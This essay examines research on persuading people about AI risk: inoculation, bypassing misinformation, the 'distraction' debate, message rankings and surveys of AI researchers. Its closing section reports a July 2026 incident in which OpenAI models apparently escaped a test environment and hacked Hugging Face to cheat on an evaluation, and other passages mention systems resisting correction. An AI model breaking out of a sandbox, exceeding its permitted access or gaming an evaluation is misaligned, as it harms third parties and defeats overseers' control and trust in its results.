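Inoculation means warning people that they may meet a misleading argument, showing them a weak version of it, and refuting it before anyone tries to persuade them with it. Some inoculations address a single claim, while others use a video or a game to teach people to recognise a technique, such as emotional manipulation.

The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), concludes that inoculation makes people more resistant to false claims and generally better at telling true ones from false. In the studies it cites, the effects lasted at least a week, and three months or more when people received brief reminders. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five further experiments, with 11,759 people, on how long the effects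 last. But some inoculations made people slightly more doubtful of accurate news.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) reports experiments in which discrediting a source beforehand did not clearly reduce people's reliance on what it told them, but refuting the claim afterwards did. Telling an audience that LeCun used to work for Meta may therefore achieve less than answering him. There is also less evidence about attitudes than about beliefs. In *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers have concentrated on whether people think a claim is accurate and paid too little attention to whether it still sways them.

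Inoculation would suit an advocate who speaks before a critic does, and most Americans have probably never heard the argument that intelligence doesn't lead to a desire to dominate. But the method depends on the audience first hearing a weakened form of the argument. This does no harm if the argument is false, but if it is partly right, listeners learn to dismiss something they should have considered. A critic could just as easily inoculate them against the advocate.

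### Leaving the claim alone

Bypassing avoids repetition altogether. The speaker doesn't mention the doubtful claim and offers other true information that bears on the same decision.

Calabrese and Albarracín (2023), in *Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it*, compared the two methods in three experiments on genetically modified food. In the first two, participants read a false article saying that modified corn caused severe allergic reactions. In the third, they read an article about a retracted study linking it to tumours. Some participants then read a detailed correction, while others read an article saying that modified crops relieve hunger (in the first experiment) or help bees (in the other two). A control group read nothing further or something irrelevant. The table shows how strongly each group then supported restricting modified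 food and believed the false claim.

| Experiment | Outcome | Bypassing | Correction | False claim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (360 people) | Support for restrictions, 1–5 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| 1 | Belief in the claim, 1–5 | 2.18 | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| 2 (303 people) | Support for restrictions, 1–5 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
| 2 | Belief in the claim, 1–5 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 2.96 |
| 3 (772 people) | Support for restrictions, 1–5 | 3.27 | 3.29 | 3.58 |
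| 3 | Share believing the claim | 81% | 56% | 76% |

Bypassing reduced support for restrictions as much as correction did, but it mostly left the false belief in place. In the third experiment, four-fifths of the people who had read about bees still believed the claim about tumours. So bypassing can help an advocate who wants support for a policy, but not one who wants the audience to be well informed.

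*Bypassing versus correcting misinformation* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2024) reports six further experiments with false headlines, in which bypassing generally changed attitudes and intentions more than correction did. Bypassing worked better when people were judging the headline's accuracy as they read it. The two methods did equally well when people were already deciding whether modified food was good or bad, probably because that first verdict anchored their later judgments.

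The corrections in these experiments simply negated the claim. Those in the 2023 study explained why the claim was wrong, and bypassing had no advantage over them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* says that corrections work best when they give a detailed reason. Bypassing may therefore have beaten only a weak kind of correction. Albarracín herself warned against concluding that bypassing is always superior, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Is ‘Bypassing’ a Better Way to Battle Misinformation?*.

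In the group's most recent paper, a 2025 review, Lee and Albarracín argue that the choice depends on the speaker's aim. Teachers and journalists should correct false beliefs whether or not anyone acts on them. Someone who wants to change behaviour should correct a belief only if it drives the behaviour, and often it doesn't. Across many studies, the average correlation between belief and behaviour was 0.17, so differences in belief accounted for about 3% of the differences in behaviour. Similarly, in a trial in Peru reported in *Effects of debunking interventions on endorsement of alternative medicine* (2026), debunking a folk remedy called egg cleanse weakened people's reasons for using it but had much less effect on their willingness to use it.

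Lee and Albarracín think bypassing may work best on people who haven't yet formed an attitude. Probably fewer Americans were undecided about AI in September 2026 than a few years earlier, as just over half already expected it to do them more harm than good. The experiments have also mainly concerned claims about consequences, such as "this corn causes allergies". Many objections to AI risk are claims about what AI is like or whether some kind of AI can exist, such as LeCun's claim about drives. Lee and Albarracín conjecture that bypassing would work even better against such claims.

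Bypassing would also be harder in front of an opponent. In these experiments, no one pointed out that the article about bees hadn't mentioned allergies. A critic on the same stage would point out such an omission and would probably repeat the objection. Calabrese and Albarracín expect bypassing to be less effective when the original claim is prominent in people's minds.

### When nobody has agreed what is false

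Almost all this research, apart from O'Keefe's and the AI Impacts survey, starts from a claim that the researchers know to be false or misleading. When Schmid and Betsch's participants moved away from the denier's view, their beliefs became more accurate. We can't judge accuracy in the same way for beliefs about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about that chance, so an answer that moves a listener from one group's figure to the other's might correct an error or create one.

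The research on corrections applies to the parts of the dispute that people can check. A critic who says that no AI system has ever resisted shutdown in a test, or that language models can't do original mathematics, is wrong, and an advocate can repeat the claim, explain the error and expect little backfire. A critic can do the same when an advocate overstates what a test found. The research applies much less well to predictions that informed people dispute, such as "machines will never want power" or "society will have time to adapt". Anyone who presents these predictions as misinformation is claiming more certainty than the evidence supports.

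O'Keefe's result applies best here because it concerns only how far people move towards the speaker's view, whether or not the speaker is right. For the same reason, it doesn't favour advocates over critics. A critic who explains how a machine with ordinary goals might resist shutdown, and then argues against that claim, should gain as much as an advocate who states a critic's objection and then answers it.

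Some objections, such as Pinker's point about observation and experiment, have only a partial answer. An advocate who wants to inform people as well as persuade them should admit how much that answer leaves open. Based on O'Keefe's evidence, this admission will probably lose the advocate a little support.

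## The case for talking about present harms first

People who disagree about whether AI could end humanity often agree that discussion of AI risk should begin with the harms people can already see. Critics such as Timnit Gebru think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Some advocates of rules to prevent extinction think such talk doesn't move the public to act, and hope that worry about jobs or children will help bring those rules about.

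"Present harms" is a loose label. It usually covers biased decisions, misinformation and chatbots hurting vulnerable users, all of which have happened. It also tends to cover mass unemployment, which is still mostly a forecast.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the critics' complaint that concern about an unlikely catastrophe takes talent, funding and attention away from people AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised communities. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which takes the critics'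 side, adds that the public may come to accept present harms for the sake of averting an apocalypse.

Critics have mostly made this argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where it is hard to see exactly what it assumes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate the discussion of policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
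2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

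Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm.

AI executives are prominent in the debate, and several signed the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But so did academics, politicians and philanthropists who had no AI company to protect. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives gained their influence over policy while playing down risks. This shows that executives can dominate a debate without warning of extinction, but such warnings may still help them.

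The reply about how companies frame the discussion relies on a few anecdotes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline, so Google was evidently worried about a present failure. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company's agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about safety. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI would rather restrict discussion of harms than use extinction as a distraction, but a company could do both.

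California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. So politicians had not stopped addressing present harms by 2024, although nobody knows how much more they would have done if they had never heard that AI might cause extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because concern about a very large risk can make people look harder at smaller ones. They concede that there could still be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. They judge the argument largely unsupported overall. One of them, Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at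 the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

The critics' best reply is to give up the first premise. They need to show only that institutions have limited time and money and that talk of extinction uses up more of these than it brings in, not that it enriches investors or empowers executives. Suppose a legislature holds ten hours of hearings on AI a year, all on present harms. If warnings of extinction raise the total to twenty hours, with eight on extinction, present harms gain two hours. If the total rises only to fourteen, still with eight on extinction, present harms lose four. Attention to AI rises in both cases, so increased news coverage of AI alone can't tell us which has happened.

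Even if attention does move away from present harms, whether that is a loss depends on how likely the catastrophe is, as Steven Byrnes argued about the Toronto debate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that doubts about speculative threats make other problems relatively more attractive to work on. The distraction argument also appeals to people who want opposite things from government. Four of the speakers analysed in *Why They Disagree* complained that fear of doom crowds out real concerns and leads to harmful restrictions on AI.

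### Three experiments with frightening headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments on separate groups, with 10,800 people in total. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

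In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

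The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
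| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
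| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, while their ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In the June experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

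The May result for impact is the only one that favours the critics, and it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, which is close to what the critics predict. The June experiment was larger and did not find this again. Its unadjusted figures imply that it could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not one of 0.42. The experiments also differed in other ways, since half of May's participants were British and each person in May rated only one statement of each kind. On balance, the evidence is against a large distracting effect on people who have just read some headlines, but a small one remains possible.

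Some advocates have read more into this. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study to show that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

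### Worry, attention and money

A person answering a survey can rate every harm as serious, but a newspaper editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with an afternoon for hearings has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did not study these choices, and no experiment on the public's ratings could tell us what editors, foundations or committees would choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view.

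According to one theory, people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat drives out concern about an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of this theory. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, although worry about climate change did not fall. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that there were fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, even though daily Twitter use was growing.

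So a critic can accept everything in Hoes and Gilardi's table and still say that talk of extinction crowds present harms out of public discussion. This is probably the critics' strongest position, but the pandemic is an imperfect comparison. COVID-19 was an emergency that closed schools and offices, while warnings about AI are one news story among many. Extinction and biased software are also both AI issues. They may therefore compete more directly, since the same committee handles both, or they may help each other, since one law can cover both.

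To find out whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms, researchers would have to track grants, hearings and news coverage during a surge of such warnings and estimate what would have happened without it. Swoboda and colleagues point to steady or growing searches for topics in AI ethics, and to continued funding for organisations that work on them. This evidence makes a collapse of interest in present harms implausible, but it can't rule out a smaller loss, because ChatGPT was raising interest in everything about AI at the time.

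### Why some advocates want to lead with something else

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They accept that AI might cause human extinction, but don't think telling people so will get laws passed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they and their colleagues argue that politicians will side with the technology lobby unless voters care enough to object, and that years of prominent warnings have not made voters care enough.

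The warnings did win agreement. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Trippenbach and colleagues complain about what people did afterwards. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the statement appeared, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that searches are a crude measure of political interest, but the contrast needs some explanation.

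Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and existing view of the world. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss the message. They suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it, so what moved them to act may not move others.

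The evidence for this theory has weakened. In a typical experiment, people write about their own death or a neutral topic such as watching television, and after a delay they rate essays that praise or criticise their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and colleagues, 2023) reports a set of failed attempts to reproduce such effects. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on a narrower prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 of a standard deviation, but estimates corrected for selective publication and flexible analysis ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

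The argument also has an internal difficulty, because the story that drew the public in, Adam Raine's, was about the death of a child. If reminders of death made people turn away, coverage of his case should have put them off too.

People who reject the extinction warning also give other reasons. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, many said that other problems mattered more, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Someone avoiding the thought of death might well not say so, or even know it. But an advocate could try to answer the stated reasons.

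Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger after ten years, and most people guess far too low. Forecasts such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, may therefore feel unrealistic and be easy to dismiss. The bias is well established and affects even educated people who know about it, including advocates, so it doesn't show whose forecast is right. It also doesn't apply to every warning, because people don't need to think about growth rates to understand that someone might use AI to make a virus.

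Trippenbach and colleagues' third reason is that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and parents can imagine losing a child far more easily than they can imagine machines outcompeting humanity. The 1983 film *The Day After* did move public opinion about a nuclear war that had never happened, but Trippenbach and colleagues reply that millions of people then alive had lived through the bombing of cities, and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

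This third reason fits the search data best, because it explains why one death could hold people's attention when the death of everyone did not. But it still relies on studies of memory to support a claim about political action. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

### Eighteen messages and how people ranked them

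A study on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

The survey used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and people picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared three or four times per person and about 3,500 times in total. This is easier than ranking all 18 messages, and it prevents people from calling everything "very important".

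Suppose Ana sees four messages, on jobs, children, weapons and extinction. Asked to rate how strongly each moved her out of ten, she would give them 9, 8, 7 and 6. She picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. Ben would rate them only 4, 3, 2 and 1, but he makes the same choices. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Jobs scores +1, extinction scores −1, and the other two score 0. These scores don't show that extinction moves Ana more than jobs moves Ben. If we replaced the other three messages with complaints about dull AI-written emails, extinction might score +1 with both of them.

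In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which also had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. According to the summary of the results, existential risk was last in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the detailed account.

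The result for weapons complicates the advice to talk about present harms. People found messages about an AI-assisted attack with a weapon of mass destruction more compelling than messages about inequality, even though no such attack has happened. Trippenbach and colleagues think fears about global security at the time may have raised the score for weapons. Those messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An advocate mainly worried about misuse therefore has less reason to switch to present harms than one mainly worried about losing control of AI.

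Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. The mental health average was low largely because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the average would have been about zero. A differently worded warning about extinction might have done better too, though wording probably doesn't fully explain why that theme did poorly with most age groups.

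### What the ranking cannot show

Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst scaling, which can't establish their conclusion that messages about existential risk are "ineffective" with the general public. *Using best-worst scaling to inform policy decisions in Africa* explains that the technique makes people choose among options even when they like all of them. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives* says that a low-ranked item in its results is only less important than the others on the list. The Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares raised its estimates of the danger, so messages about existential risk can persuade people who choose to listen.

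To find out whether a message works, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who didn't. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes such a comparison from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had people rate many short messages, then tested four of them. All four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. So people can prefer one message to another even when the choice makes little difference to what they intend to do.

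Researchers disagree about how well such ratings predict persuasion. People who find a message persuasive tend to change their minds more, but this could be because some people are easily persuaded and rate every message highly. In that case, the ratings wouldn't show which message works best. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes this objection, but also cites a study in which anti-vaping advertisements that people rated as more persuasive did more to reduce their later susceptibility to vaping. Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking is therefore some evidence about which messages would work, but weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

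Such an experiment could measure people's intentions instead of waiting for them to write to their representatives. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies and found that the advantage of one message over another was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Researchers could show each person messages on a single theme, show a control group nothing, and ask everyone whether they would sign a petition.

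There is already some reason to doubt that jobs would do as well in that experiment as in the ranking. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, they gave 2,440 Americans either no date or a forecast that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The dates made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology, but hardly changed their support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry, perhaps because people found it more believable.

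Menon and Zhang tested whether it matters how soon a threat is expected, not whether a threat to jobs moves people more than the threat of extinction. But their result counts against the idea that people will demand action once a threat to their work feels near. Protecting children may be a better campaign theme, since people in both parties already expect the state to do it.

The ranking is also more than a year old. Since October 2025, Americans have read about AI agents escaping their developers' control, so an AI takeover may now seem less remote to them. But the poll by The Argument showed that people can believe in the danger without making it a priority. If a new sample saw the same 18 messages today, existential risk might score higher, but it could easily still come last. Advocates may not have to choose one theme. In focus groups in July and August 2026, the message that worked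 best moved from current problems to future ones, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

### Whether concern carries over to catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues' plan depends on a "spillover" from everyday harms to extinction. Worry about everyday harms might make people worry more about extinction, or laws passed because of those harms might also reduce the risk of extinction. The plan could succeed through the laws even if nobody became more afraid of extinction.

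Psychologists call the spread of worry from one danger to another affect generalisation. It is the opposite of a finite pool of worry, and *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the evidence on the two as mixed. Hoes and Gilardi found a hint of affect generalisation in February 2024, when headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, but the effect was weaker in June. Their article concentrates on how headlines about extinction affect concern about present harms, whereas the advocates' plan depends on worry spreading from present harms to extinction.

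Critics who make the distraction argument assume that attention to one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other, while the advocates assume that it helps. If the critics are right, a campaign about jobs and children would leave less attention for extinction, which would defeat the advocates' purpose. If the advocates' assumption is generally true, talk of extinction should help with present harms, and critics have little reason to object to it. Talk of present harms could help with extinction without the reverse being true, but somebody would have to show this before an advocate could add the critics' reason for talking about present harms to his own.

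It is easier to assess whether laws prompted by present harms would also help with catastrophic risks, because we can look at what a given law would do. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the response to suicides linked to chatbots could include safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could also apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy, though they offer the comparison as a guide and not a prediction. They also say that the process could stop at age limits or parental controls, or provoke companies into dismissing the subject as a moral panic.

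Whether a campaign about present harms also helps prevent catastrophe depends on what it asks for. People who fear for their jobs might reasonably ask for retraining, income support or limits on automation. The first two would do nothing about a system that resists correction, and limits on automation would help only if they kept such systems out of important work. A campaign to protect children might ask for parental controls, which wouldn't help either, or for independent testing, which comes closer. But a test of how a chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers won't show whether the model would copy itself to another server. Testing before release would also miss experiments inside laboratories, which Thane Ruthenis thought were the more serious danger. An advocate who starts with children and wants protection from catastrophe will have to ask for wider tests, and for tests during development,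 and will probably have to explain why.

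## How researchers, voters and lawmakers respond differently

Messages about jobs and children rank well with the general public, but they may not work with AI engineers or members of the House of Lords, who know different things and trust different people. Advocates have tried different approaches with each group.

### What AI experts know about the argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had published on machine learning, studied it at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics. Field asked respondents how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks.

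All of the respondents in Field's survey knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, an idea the loss-of-control argument depends on heavily, or knew only the name. Another 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract overstates the knowledge gap by saying that only 21% had *heard* of it.

Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The link was weaker on other questions. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

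Few of these experts dismissed the subject. While 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a terrorist using a model to make a virus. Advocates shouldn't assume that a researcher who scoffs at AGI sees no serious danger.

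### Whether unfamiliarity causes doubt

Field suggests that experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with it. If so, advocates should explain the basic concepts before arguing about anything else. But scepticism could instead be the reason experts don't know the research, since people who think AI risk is silly have less reason to read about it than those who find it plausible.

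The pattern also partly reflects who answered. Field's percentages imply that seven or eight respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They naturally knew the vocabulary, and their average answer shows that hardly any of them thought we could always turn AI off. Between 20 and 26 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight". If these included all the safety researchers, a little over 20% of the others who knew the term thought we could always turn AI off. This is still well below 41%, but chance could easily produce such a gap between groups this small.

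The same survey supports the opposite inference no better than it supports Field's. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about machine learning itself, but this doesn't show that people worry about AI because they don't know how it works. Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it, as 51% of them thought that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

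Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, chosen at random. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what we want, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article.

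Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But some readers raised objections that advocates can't answer by defining unfamiliar concepts. One accused the writer of naively extrapolating from a graph, and another saw dramatic storytelling but no evidence.

The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study could list the advocates' best arguments but barely changed their estimates, while the newcomers who heard Nate Soares at Harvard raised theirs. Unfamiliarity probably matters most when someone first hears that a machine could resist shutdown without wanting power, and much less once they have understood that argument and found it weak. To test this, researchers could offer a course on AI safety to a random half of a group of engineers and survey both halves a year later.

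### Researchers' other worries

Researchers may take a danger seriously and still have other priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

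Even the leading worry got only about a tenth of the answers, because the team sorted them into 51 categories. Another 4.0% were about alignment and control, which many advocates would count as the same danger. Because an answer could fall into both categories, the two together account for at most 7.4%, about the same as the figure for jobs. Asking for one worry also measures which risk is most salient to researchers, not which risks they believe in. A researcher who answered "misinformation" might well have agreed with Field's statement about catastrophic risks.

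Researchers' concerns varied with their expectations about AGI. About 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The second group was more likely to name hype, at 10% against 2%. An advocate who opens with superintelligence may therefore remind some researchers of the hype that worries them most. But few of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment either, and that group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

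O’Donovan and colleagues conclude from their survey that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But they collected the answers in June and July 2024, and more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results may not reflect what engineers at AI companies think now. O’Donovan and colleagues also point out that scientists and officials have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found to be flawed. Advocates who blame researchers' doubts on ignorance risk making the same mistake.

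### Starting with the faults of current systems

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts and asked what they thought of the standard arguments for existential risk. In Field's summary, machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by their peers, with less philosophy in it. Field also drew the nine statements in the survey from 42 of these interviews. Gates did the interviews before ChatGPT came out, when many researchers still found talk of AGI embarrassing, so some of their objections may have faded since.

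One advocate who speaks mostly to engineers on military, space and public health projects hardly mentions existential risk at first. He talks about problems with today's systems, including specification gaming, in which a system achieves the literal goal it was given in a way nobody intended, and how hard these systems are to test, understand and protect from attackers. At the end he adds that the same faults could be catastrophic in a much more powerful system. He says he gets almost no pushback, and that listeners often reach that conclusion before he does. When he mentions reasons not to worry, such as that nobody would be foolish enough to deploy a dangerous system without safeguards, they usually reject those reasons themselves.

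The advocate is arguing from the engineers' own premises. Their employers won't deploy an unreliable system, so they already believe that nobody should put one in charge of something important. He doesn't have to convince them of anything about minds or the far future. He recalls real resistance only when he opened with long-term concerns, or when his listeners already knew the philosophical arguments and had rejected them.

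His account is one man's recollection, and he thinks the approach might fail with researchers at a commercial start-up. His main aim was also to get engineers to work on the safety of current systems, so agreeing with him about catastrophe committed them to little. Another advocate who used the same approach found that people readily agreed but then did nothing differently. The argument also leaves out a step. A young technology always has faults, and engineers usually fix them, so a listener may ask, as Narayanan and Kapoor would, why these faults would end up killing everyone. To answer, the advocate has to explain why a capable system might hide its faults or resist repair, which is the argument he had put off.

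### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). This was an example of specification gaming outside the laboratory. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

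People interpreted the incident differently even when they agreed about most of the facts. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in. She thinks that talk of machines going rogue lets OpenAI escape responsibility and advertises how powerful its products are. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about advertising but rejects the idea that OpenAI staged the incident. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes the security professor Oli Buckley, who denied that the AI had wanted to hack anything. In Buckley's view, people had created a test that rewarded reaching an objective and had deliberately relaxed the usual controls.

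Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but argues that this is no reason to play the incident down. OpenAI set a goal, and the system pursued it in a way that OpenAI would have forbidden if anyone had thought of it. Gary Marcus, who took Pinker's side in 2022, called the incident a wake-up call in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* and urged the industry to slow down or pause.

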